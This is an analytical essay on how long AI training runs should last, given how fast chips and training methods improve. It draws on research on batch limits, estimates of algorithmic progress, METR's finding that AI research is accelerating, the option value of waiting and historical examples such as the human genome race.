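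Reinforcement learning has similar limits. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) draws on earlier research to give two conditions that extra chips must meet to shorten a run. The chips must process a larger batch without making each step much slower, and the batch must stay below or near the critical size.

Even with well-chosen batches, chips have to exchange results before they can continue, and each exchange takes time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works out the largest model that can finish training in a given time, regardless of the number of chips:

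parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

The formula assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter and four exchanges per layer in every step, where a layer is one of the stages the input passes through in the model. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange, each step takes at least about 4 milliseconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in three months therefore has about 400 trillion parameters, and training it takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

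That is far beyond any existing model, but the limit falls quickly as the run gets shorter. The compute needed rises with the square of the number of parameters, so a run a third as long has a ninth of the limit. For a one-day run, the limit is about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, only twenty times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Larger batches would raise it. A batch of 17 million tokens, the size Merrill and colleagues measured, would raise it about seventeenfold if their result holds for much larger models.

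Efficiency falls well before a run reaches this limit. Epoch AI estimates that in a three-month run, chips begin to spend more time moving data than calculating at around 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If batches can grow as fast as one study of critical batch size suggests, this threshold rises to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A shorter run needs more chips at once, so it would reach the threshold with less total compute.

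A developer can also keep the batch the same and divide each step among more chips. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) simulated this on H100 chips. Using eight times as many chips made training only 2.7 times faster for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a projected 3.75 times faster for a 70-billion-parameter model. Dividing the larger model's work further gave no more speed. A renter would therefore pay for about three times as many chip-hours for the smaller model and twice as many for the larger one. This increase is far larger than the 12% or 40% to be gained by waiting.

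Splitting training across many chips may become harder as developers run short of new text and train repeatedly on the same data. Min found that smaller batches than usual give better models in that case, probably because their noisier adjustments keep the model from fitting the repeated text too closely. In one comparison, a large batch on 64 chips gave the best result under a short deadline, but a small batch on 16 chips did better when the deadline was four times as long.

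Min also extrapolated these results to a 70-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on 10 trillion tokens. Getting close to the best possible result would take about 6,100 chips and 22.6 years, more than six times the 3.6 years that the formula allows when only chips improve. Min treats the estimate as an illustration, because the experiments used far smaller models and much less text. A developer with a deadline would have to stop sooner or use larger batches, and either way accept a somewhat worse model.

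## How fast is AI training becoming more efficient, and what run length does that imply?

The best length for a training run is one divided by the combined rate at which chips and training methods improve. Researchers mostly agree on the rate for chips, but their estimates for methods range from about twofold to tenfold a year, and a few are much higher.

Epoch AI estimates from its database of AI hardware that chip price-performance has grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year, with a likely range of 1.25 to 1.47. This is close to the 1.33 that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022. The uncertainty about hardware has little effect on the best run length. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best run is 9.1 months at the slow end of the hardware range and 8.1 months at the fast end. The uncertainty about algorithms matters far more. Epoch AI's range for them is twofold to sixfold a year,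 which, with hardware improving at 1.35, shortens the best run from 12.1 months at the slow end to 5.7 at the fast end.

### How researchers measure better methods

Sevilla and colleagues' limit of 14 to 15 months is based on a 2020 image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the study tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012. Its result implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

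Language models have improved faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of them from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. This is a 2.83-fold gain per year, close to Epoch AI's threefold figure. But newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Whitfill argued in a 2025 analysis, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain to about twofold.

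Epoch AI handled this problem differently in its sixfold estimate from December 2025. It put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It then compared models within each of three generations of LLaMA, Meta's family of openly available models. Models of the same generation share a training recipe but differ in compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 points of capability. The best new models were gaining about 0.30 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. Getting 0.30 points from compute alone would take about six times as much of it, so methods were improving about sixfold a year.

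The estimate therefore depends heavily on twelve LLaMA models. The first generation gives fivefold progress, the second gives fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. Extra compute helped the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so the same improvement in capability counts as a larger saving in compute. The researchers are suspicious of the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range for yearly progress is 1 to 50 times, which would put the best run length anywhere from under 3 months to 40 months.

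The table combines the main estimates with a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips. The tenfold figure comes from rumours Davidson mentions about what AI companies see internally.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | Combined growth rate | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 14.3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 3 | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
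| Epoch AI, from benchmarks | 6 | 2.09 | 5.7 months |
| Company rumours | 10 | 2.60 | 4.6 months |

Epoch AI estimates a run length of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Its later estimate of algorithmic progress implies a run slightly shorter than 6.1 months.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

To find out which methods help large runs more than small ones, Gundlach and colleagues first removed improvements, one at a time, from a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM, come to a factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured a factor of only 7.9 when they tested all the changes at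 once.

Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, however, improved efficiency more at larger scales. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolate that at 2023 compute levels, about 10^22 FLOP, even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text also improved efficiency more in large runs. Measured in growth rates, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

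Their total is a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. At that rate the best run would last 11.5 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is about 2.5 times a year over the same eleven years, so the two estimates differ by less than the gap between 2.1 and 2.83. The 3,360-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

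The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the models are about twice as efficient as the Transformer at every size. Anyone deciding whether to wait needs to know how much better next year's methods will be than this year's at the compute they plan to use, and a long-run average that starts from the LSTM can badly overstate that improvement.

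Davidson guesses that companies already measure something close to this when they compare successive models, between which training compute grows only a few-fold. In his invented example, holding compute fixed reduces a year's gain only from threefold to 2.5-fold. That would lengthen the best run from 8.6 to 9.9 months, which is a small change compared with the disagreement over the rate itself.

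Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data, and that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used small models to try to separate the effects of data and model design. They compared the model recipe of the 2019 GPT-2 with that of the much newer OLMo-2, and a 2019 collection of web pages with larger, better filtered ones from 2025. Changing the data made the bigger difference, but they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

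The distinction matters for deciding whether to wait because a developer can probably switch to better data partway through a run more easily than to a new model design. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the best run would last about 17 months instead of 8.6 if the developer could adopt every improvement as soon as it appeared.

### Matching an old model is easier than building a better one

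Some of the highest estimates are of catch-up progress, which is how quickly it takes less compute to match an existing level of capability. MIRI drew a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that got the most capability from their training compute, and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A reader of MIRI's essay thought it overestimated catch-up progress, but found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score reasonable, if slightly high.

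A follower can train a small model on the output of a larger and better one, which is called distillation, but a company trying to build the best model in the world has no better model to copy. Epoch AI left distilled models out of its sixfold estimate. The rate rose to about ninefold when it looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

Similar estimates can also measure different kinds of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of using a finished model. The essay argues that this cost has fallen mainly because companies distil their best models into smaller ones.

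If training efficiency improves 16- to 60-fold a year, the best run length would be between 2.7 and 3.9 months. That may be a fair guide for a company that only wants to match last year's best model, but a company at the frontier gains less by waiting.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

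"Most" allows for some larger models. The forum user Vladimir Nesov suggested in a reply to backslashN that Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods introduced since then may have made training about three times as efficient. These are guesses, because Anthropic hasn't published figures for individual models.

Kaplan's statement fits Epoch AI's benchmark analysis, in which better methods contributed about 0.30 of the 0.55 points the best models gained each year, though he gave no yearly rate. It also makes it harder to argue that algorithmic progress depends on ever-larger runs, because Claude models improved quickly in 2026, mostly with less compute than the largest 2025 runs probably used. But Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining methods up to 2023, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, so their result could be right for the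 period they studied and still be a poor guide to recent progress.

### Did progress double in 2026?

The best evidence on the current rate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

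The published case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made before the latest internal models were added, was about 1.7.

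Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that this estimate is lower either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration is less than 1.9.

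METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic was more cautious in the public version of its report, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator.

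A forum post, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate did not jump in this way until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic got the same one-time boost a year later and then moved ahead, and progress at the frontier as a whole has not doubled in speed a second time. Epoch AI's own index supports the first part of this explanation. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

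Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, though. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which can't come from reinforcement learning because that stage comes after pretraining. This evidence is from OpenAI, not Anthropic, but it suggests that something besides reasoning training sped up in 2026. METR's doubling is therefore plausible for Anthropic, while the 1.4 figure is a safer guide to the industry as a whole.

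The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a one-time boost leaves progress at a new steady rate, while help from AI could keep raising that rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even maintaining the faster rate takes more and more help from AI, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

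### What a doubling does to the best run

If the combined growth rate of chips and methods doubles, the best run length halves, from 8.6 months to 4.3. But METR's estimate is of capability growth, which comes from using more compute as well as better methods. If capability growth has doubled and compute growth has not, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates that they are improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 2.5 if methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, and 3 if the two contributed equally.

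Doubling a growth rate squares the yearly factor, so threefold progress a year becomes ninefold, not sixfold. The next table starts from the threefold rate and keeps the factor for chips at 1.35.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 8.6 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 4.7 | 6.5 months |
| Twice as fast | 9 | 4.8 months |
| 2.5 times as fast | 16 | 3.9 months |
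| 3 times as fast | 27 | 3.3 months |

The rates in the last two rows are well above even the rumoured tenfold rate. If progress was already sixfold before its pace doubled, it would now be 36-fold, which is even harder to believe. Either the earlier rate was lower, or benchmark scores exaggerate the acceleration. For a developer that fixes its methods at the start of a run, roughly four and a half to six and a half months seems a reasonable estimate of the best run length in late 2026.

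Misjudging the best run length does not matter much, because even a run twice that length achieves only about a quarter less effective compute. At the doubled rate, progress makes up that loss in less than six weeks.

A developer may also expect the rate to change before its deadline. Suppose the combined rate is 1.40 now and will suddenly double. If the change comes more than about six months before the deadline, the developer should wait for it and start 4.3 months before the deadline. If the change comes later, it should start 8.6 months before the deadline, as it would if the rate stayed at 1.40. Near the six-month mark the two plans give almost equal results, so a small change in the forecast can move the best start date by more than four months.

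## What does the formula leave out, and do developers follow it?

A training run of length 1/g is best for a developer that has a deadline and gains nothing by finishing early. AI companies have rivals, so a model is usually worth more if it comes out sooner. When the calculation includes losses from delay, 1/g becomes the longest a run should last, and a developer in a hurry should train for less time.

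### The cost of a later release

Suppose that a model's value depends on its effective compute and its release date:

value = (effective compute)^a × e^(-r × release date)

The exponent a describes how much extra compute is worth. If a is 0.5, a model needs four times the effective compute to be worth twice as much. The rate r describes how fast delay reduces the value. A run that starts S years from now and lasts L years has effective compute proportional to L e^(gS), and its developer releases the model in year S + L. Taking logarithms and dropping constants gives:

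ln(value) = a ln L + (ag - r)S - rL

The start date S appears only in the middle term. If ag is greater than r, each year of waiting makes the model more valuable. Both rates are constant, so this never changes, and a developer without a deadline would wait forever. If r is greater than ag, waiting makes the model less valuable, and the developer should start at once. The slope with respect to L is then a/L - r, which is zero when the run lasts a/r years.

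In the first case, a developer with a deadline should wait and then train for 1/g. In the second case, r is greater than ag, so a/r is less than 1/g. Neither case calls for a run longer than 1/g.

The values of a and r are hard to guess separately, but only their ratio matters. A developer can estimate the ratio by asking how much extra effective compute would make up for releasing the model a month later. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, a month's wait brings about 12% more effective compute. A developer that would accept a month's delay for a smaller gain should wait.

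| Extra effective compute that makes up for a month's delay | When to start | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6 months before the deadline | 8.6 months |
| 12% | makes almost no difference | about 8.6 months |
| 20% | now | 5.5 months |
| 40% | now | 3 months |
| 100% | now | 1.4 months |

A developer whose model must keep up with the best on the market probably belongs in the lower half of the table. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold. If a model's value depends on how its effective compute compares with the frontier's, a month's delay lowers that value as much as losing a fifth of the model's effective compute. A developer with a fixed budget should then start immediately and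 train for about 4.4 months.

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general version of this rule and apply it to decisions such as when an animal should mature and when a person should retire. One should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. Before a training run starts, the reward for waiting grows at the steady rate ag, so under their rule one should wait forever or not at all. Once the run is under way, compute builds up by the same amount each day, so its percentage growth keeps falling. They find that the best time to collect such a reward is one divided by the discount rate, which matches a/r when a is 1.

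They also show that, even without a deadline, waiting need not go on forever. If the growth rate of the reward starts at twice the discount rate and falls by a factor of e every five years, the best wait is about three and a half years. A developer that expects progress to slow can therefore set a start date, even if waiting is the better choice today.

### Waiting to find out

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how good next year's methods will be. If it doesn't, waiting can be worthwhile for a different reason, because the developer may learn something in the meantime.

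Suppose a developer has six months until its deadline and can train with either an old, reliable recipe or a new one that is equally likely to be one and a half times as efficient or half as efficient. If it starts today, it can expect the equivalent of six months of training with the old recipe, whichever it picks. If it can find out which recipe is better by waiting a month, it can use the winner for the remaining five. That gives the equivalent of 7.5 months if the new recipe works and 5 if it doesn't, or 6.25 on average. Waiting is better even though the new recipe is no more efficient on average, because the developer can avoid it if it fails. With less than five months to the deadline, however, the developer should start at once.

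Economists call this gain option value. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) models a firm that can invest in today's technology or wait for a better one. The possibility of a breakthrough always raises the return the firm requires before investing in today's technology. Suppliers develop the better technology once market conditions are good enough to cover their costs, but the firm doesn't know those costs. While conditions keep reaching new highs, the breakthrough could come at any moment, so the firm waits. It invests in the existing technology only after conditions have worsened.

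Chip makers also have more reason to develop better products when demand is high, so under this model AI companies should hold back during a boom. They did the opposite in early 2026, when many signed four- or five-year contracts for chips already on sale. They probably stood to lose more from a shortage of computing power than they could gain by keeping the option to wait.

Uncertainty can also make waiting less attractive. To someone who dislikes risk, uncertain growth is worth less than steady growth with the same average, and Tannira and Bettencourt show that this works like a higher discount rate. Uncertainty favours waiting only if the developer will learn something useful in the meantime and can still act on it.

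Sevilla and colleagues conclude instead that uncertainty should make runs shorter than their formula suggests. They borrow the idea from portfolio theory that investors who can't predict the future should avoid locking up money in long projects. A developer could follow both this argument and the option-value argument by starting late and training briefly, since the first concerns a run's length and the second its start date.

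A developer can also learn from a small pilot instead of waiting or fully committing. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying now earns money immediately, but the company captures only part of any later improvement in the technology. Waiting and piloting both let the company see how good the technology becomes before it decides whether to deploy. A pilot costs money and earns none by itself, but it makes the company better at using whatever technology arrives. The table gives some of Tewari's results, in arbitrary units of value.

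| Expected future technology (today's = 1) | Share of later improvement captured by deploying now | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | -0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When an early deployment captures little of the later improvement, faster progress makes the pilot much more valuable but hardly raises the value of deploying. Deploying now is best at both the slower and faster rates of progress if the early deployment captures most of that improvement. Tewari, who works for an AI-focused investment firm, chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they are not estimates for real companies.

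The model is about companies that adopt AI, but it applies fairly well to companies that train it. The large training run corresponds to the deployment, and small experiments correspond to the pilot. The share of later improvement that an adopter captures corresponds to the share of new methods and chips that a run can still use after it has started. Competition carries over badly. Tewari includes it only as a fixed cost of deploying later, and for an AI developer that cost may be the largest in the calculation.

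AI companies run many pilots. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or answering users.

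### When progress comes from doing runs

Developers can't learn everything from small experiments. If they learn how to train large models mainly by training them, a developer that delays its run also delays some of the progress it is waiting for.

Wright's law, under which costs fall with cumulative production, describes an extreme version of this. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which most technologies became between 5% and 40% cheaper each time cumulative production doubled. At a rate of 20%, a developer that has completed ten large runs would have to complete ten more to cut its costs by a fifth. If the developer did no runs for ten years, its costs would not fall unless it could learn from other developers.

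A reader of Sevilla and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept changing the system's design and settings while it trained, then used the final setup to train a new version, called Rerun, from scratch. With only 20% of the training, Rerun won 98% of its games against the final version of the original. OpenAI could not have waited and done only the shorter run, because the team worked out the final setup during the longer one. A team that waited would have had to begin with the original setup.

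The formula can allow for this by counting only the progress that arrives while the developer is waiting. If half of the growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a developer's own large runs, the growth rate during a wait falls from 1.40 to 0.85, and a month's delay brings 7% more effective compute instead of 12%. Fewer developers would find that worth the wait. For those with a fixed deadline, the best run lengthens from 8.6 months to about 14, because starting later gains them less. But finishing a run sooner makes its lessons available for the next one, so a developer planning several models might accept a shorter run than would be best for any one of them.

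Learning by doing can also give a firm a reason to delay, according to research on single firms cited by Way and colleagues. Money spent on gaining experience is hard to recover, so a firm may wait until it is more confident that the technology will be profitable.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress in AI as partly a result of investment in compute. If this is right, and the whole field stopped investing while it waited, it would have fewer new methods when the wait ended.

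### One run or several?

In the basic formula, a developer buys its chips and chooses its methods on the first day and has a finished model on the last, but real projects are easier to divide into stages.

Chips remain useful after a run ends, but the formula counts their full price towards the run. If old chips lose value only because new ones offer 1.35 times the price-performance each year, they keep about 81% of their value after 8.6 months, so the run uses up less than a fifth of their price. A company that can use its chips for other work before and after a run is in much the same position as a renter, so it can gain by training for a short time on a large share of its chips.

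The size of modern data centres makes this practical for all but the largest models. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size each month in late 2025. If the site did them one after another, each would take about 31 hours.

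Developers also save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, mainly to recover from breakdowns. Sevilla and colleagues note that when Meta trained its OPT language model on a 128-machine cluster, failures kept the team from training continuously for more than a day or two. A checkpoint also lets a developer continue training on different chips, with better data or with a different method.

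Readers of Sevilla and colleagues disagreed about how much this weakens the argument for waiting. Some thought an existing run could benefit from new hardware and software nearly as much as a new one. Another warned that switching partway would always have drawbacks. New chips have more memory and handle some kinds of arithmetic faster, so the ideal shape of the model changes, and an old model may leave part of the new chip idle. A change made halfway through can also harm the model in ways that more training doesn't repair. This reader thought a developer could keep upgrading one model indefinitely if the main improvements were in data, but would probably have to discard it after a radical change in how chips do arithmetic.

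Suppose a better recipe appears halfway through a six-month run. Restarting would leave only three months of training, so the new recipe must be more than twice as efficient to beat finishing the old run. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by only about a third in three months. With steady progress, a developer never gains by restarting a run planned to last 1/g or less. Restarting such a run could make sense only after a sudden jump in efficiency, and even then the developer might do better to carry the old model over and use as much of the new recipe as it can.

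Reinforcement learning makes the boundary of a run even less clear. A developer can pretrain a model once and then put it through several rounds of reinforcement learning, each with newer methods and possibly newer chips, so only the pretraining is stuck with the original recipe. Kaplan's post on measuring AI progress, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), contains figures that fit this pattern. The post uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

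| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

We would expect nearly equal losses if the models in each family started from the same pretrained model or very similar ones, but the losses don't prove that they did. GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a clearly better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page, OpenAI later used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

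The *Trinity-Large-Preview* page from Arcee AI, a small American developer, describes several releases from a single training run. One is a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens of text, another is the full pretrained model after 17 trillion, and a third is a chat model that Arcee released before its reinforcement learning had finished.

A developer that releases useful models during a long project doesn't have to wait until the end for all of its returns. The formula still applies to the pretraining run, but it doesn't limit how long the developer can keep improving the resulting model.

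### A test on 95 training runs

In 2023, Epoch AI researchers and students from the Harvard AI Safety Team tested the formula directly as part of a mentorship program. They started with 746 training runs but kept only 95 after filtering, mostly because the data didn't include how long the other runs took.

The longest of the 95 runs, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. The formula's limits at the time ranged from 5.4 to 42.6 months, depending on which improvements it included. The run exceeded only the shortest limit, which combined better chips, better algorithms and growing budgets.

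The formula was much worse at describing how developers make decisions. If they delayed runs to get better chips, they should mostly have used recent ones. Instead, the average run used a chip released 2.54 years earlier, which provided about half the computing speed the same money could have bought. For runs above 10^20 FLOP, the chips were three years old on average.

The formula's central trade-off is that a developer that starts later has a shorter run but better chips. Among runs from the same year, shorter runs should therefore have had better hardware, but the analysis found this relationship only in 2016, a year with four runs in the data. Longer runs also delivered much more compute per dollar, which suggests that most developers could have got more for their money by training for longer. This result is partly due to the method, which counted the full price of the chips for each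 run, however briefly it used them.

Developers described something similar when asked, though many didn't answer or said they couldn't share the information. Members of the online community of EleutherAI, which trains open language models, said that they and other researchers didn't plan around future hardware and software because progress was too hard to predict. They also said that OpenAI had changed chips partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. This claim is second-hand, but if true, even one of the best-funded developers had not timed its run around the next generation of chips.

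Part of the reason is that hardware doesn't improve smoothly. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer that waits a few months during a flat period gets no better hardware, but waiting can be well worth it just before a new generation arrives. For example, if chips twice as good will arrive in three months, a developer whose deadline is more than six months away should wait for them. Sevilla and colleagues thought such jumps would change the best run length by only a few months, but most runs last only a few months.

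The test's author was more than 95% confident that the formula didn't describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and 85% confident that it wouldn't in future. The evidence for this is good, although most runs in the sample were small. It is much weaker evidence against the upper limit on run length, because the fear of releasing late keeps runs short even when a developer doesn't know the formula.

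An Epoch AI researcher made much the same point in a later reply, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly while chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. This is a reasonable defence of the limit, but it means short runs can't confirm the formula, because almost any theory in which developers are in a hurry would also predict them.

With a fixed deadline and a best length of 8.6 months, a three-month run achieves only 67% of the maximum effective compute. If developers were trying to get the most effective compute by a set date, many would be giving up a third of it. The version that penalizes delay fits their behavior better. In that version, three months is the right length for a developer that would want 40% more effective compute in return for waiting another month.

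### How long do large runs last?

A stricter test would look only at the largest models, whose developers have the most to lose from a badly timed run. Epoch AI later did this for language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Among the 38 with estimates of training time, runs grew longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

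At that rate, the longest frontier runs would reach Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months around May 2027. Both the trend and the limit are uncertain, so the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster or spread their runs over more data centres.

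The faster progress of 2026 makes the trend towards longer runs harder to sustain. Extending the trend backwards from May 2027 gives an expected frontier run of about 7.5 months in December 2026. If the best length has fallen to between 4.5 and 6.5 months, the trend would have passed it between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In that case, either frontier runs have stopped getting longer or some developers are now training for longer than the formula recommends.

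Public information from 2026 doesn't settle which. One developer, Arcee AI, did disclose the length of a run. It pretrained its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, released in January, in 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, after releasing two much smaller models, according to its *The Trinity Manifesto*. Lucas Atkins, the company's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that the run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips. "By that point, we're in a completely new generation of models," Atkins said. The company had spent about $20 million of its total capital of just under $50 million on the model, so being late was clearly a serious worry.

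Trinity Large is weak evidence about the frontier, though. It uses about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, so pretraining on 17 trillion tokens took roughly 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs in 2025 probably used more than about 100 times as much. The 33 days also exclude the reinforcement learning that followed.

Anthropic has said that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but that isn't enough to work out how long the runs took either. If each chip completes about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 chips but nine and a half months on 10,000. Anthropic has access to enough chips for the shorter run to be plausible, but it would have had to take them away from experiments and paying customers.

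If some developers are training for too long, they may not find out quickly. When the best length is four and a half months, a run of seven and a half months still achieves about 86% of the best result by the same deadline, and a poor choice of data could easily lower the result by more than the missing 14% or so.

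## When did later entrants win historical races, and why?

Most AI training runs are too short for a later one to overtake them, and few developers publish the dates of their runs. Projects that took years or decades are a better test of the wait calculation. Late entrants finished ahead in many of them, but that alone doesn't support the calculation, because a late entrant can also win by copying, spending more, or luck. The calculation applies only if the early entrant was stuck with old tools, the tools would have improved without its work, and the job was long enough for the improvement to matter.

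We can test whether a later entrant's success depended on the early entrant by imagining that the early entrant had never existed. In van Vogt's story, the faster ships would still have reached Alpha Centauri if the sleeping crew had stayed at home, whereas a company that copies its rival's product needs the rival to have made it first.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990 and planned to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, that would do the same in three years. On the project's original timetable, Celera had seven years to finish first. Sequencing speed only had to double about every seven years for that to be possible, and it was improving much faster.

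Celera's 300 automatic machines could produce 175,000 reads a day, according to Weitzman (2001) in *The Celera paper*. Each read was a stretch of about 540 letters of DNA. Celera's own paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reports 27 million reads in nine months, enough to cover the genome about five times.

The public project's laboratories also bought the same kind of machine. Within months of Celera's announcement, the project's leaders brought their completion date forward to 2003, and in March 1999 they promised a draft by the following spring. The project went from having sequenced about 10% of the genome to more than 90% in roughly 15 months. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project completed its sequence in April 2003.

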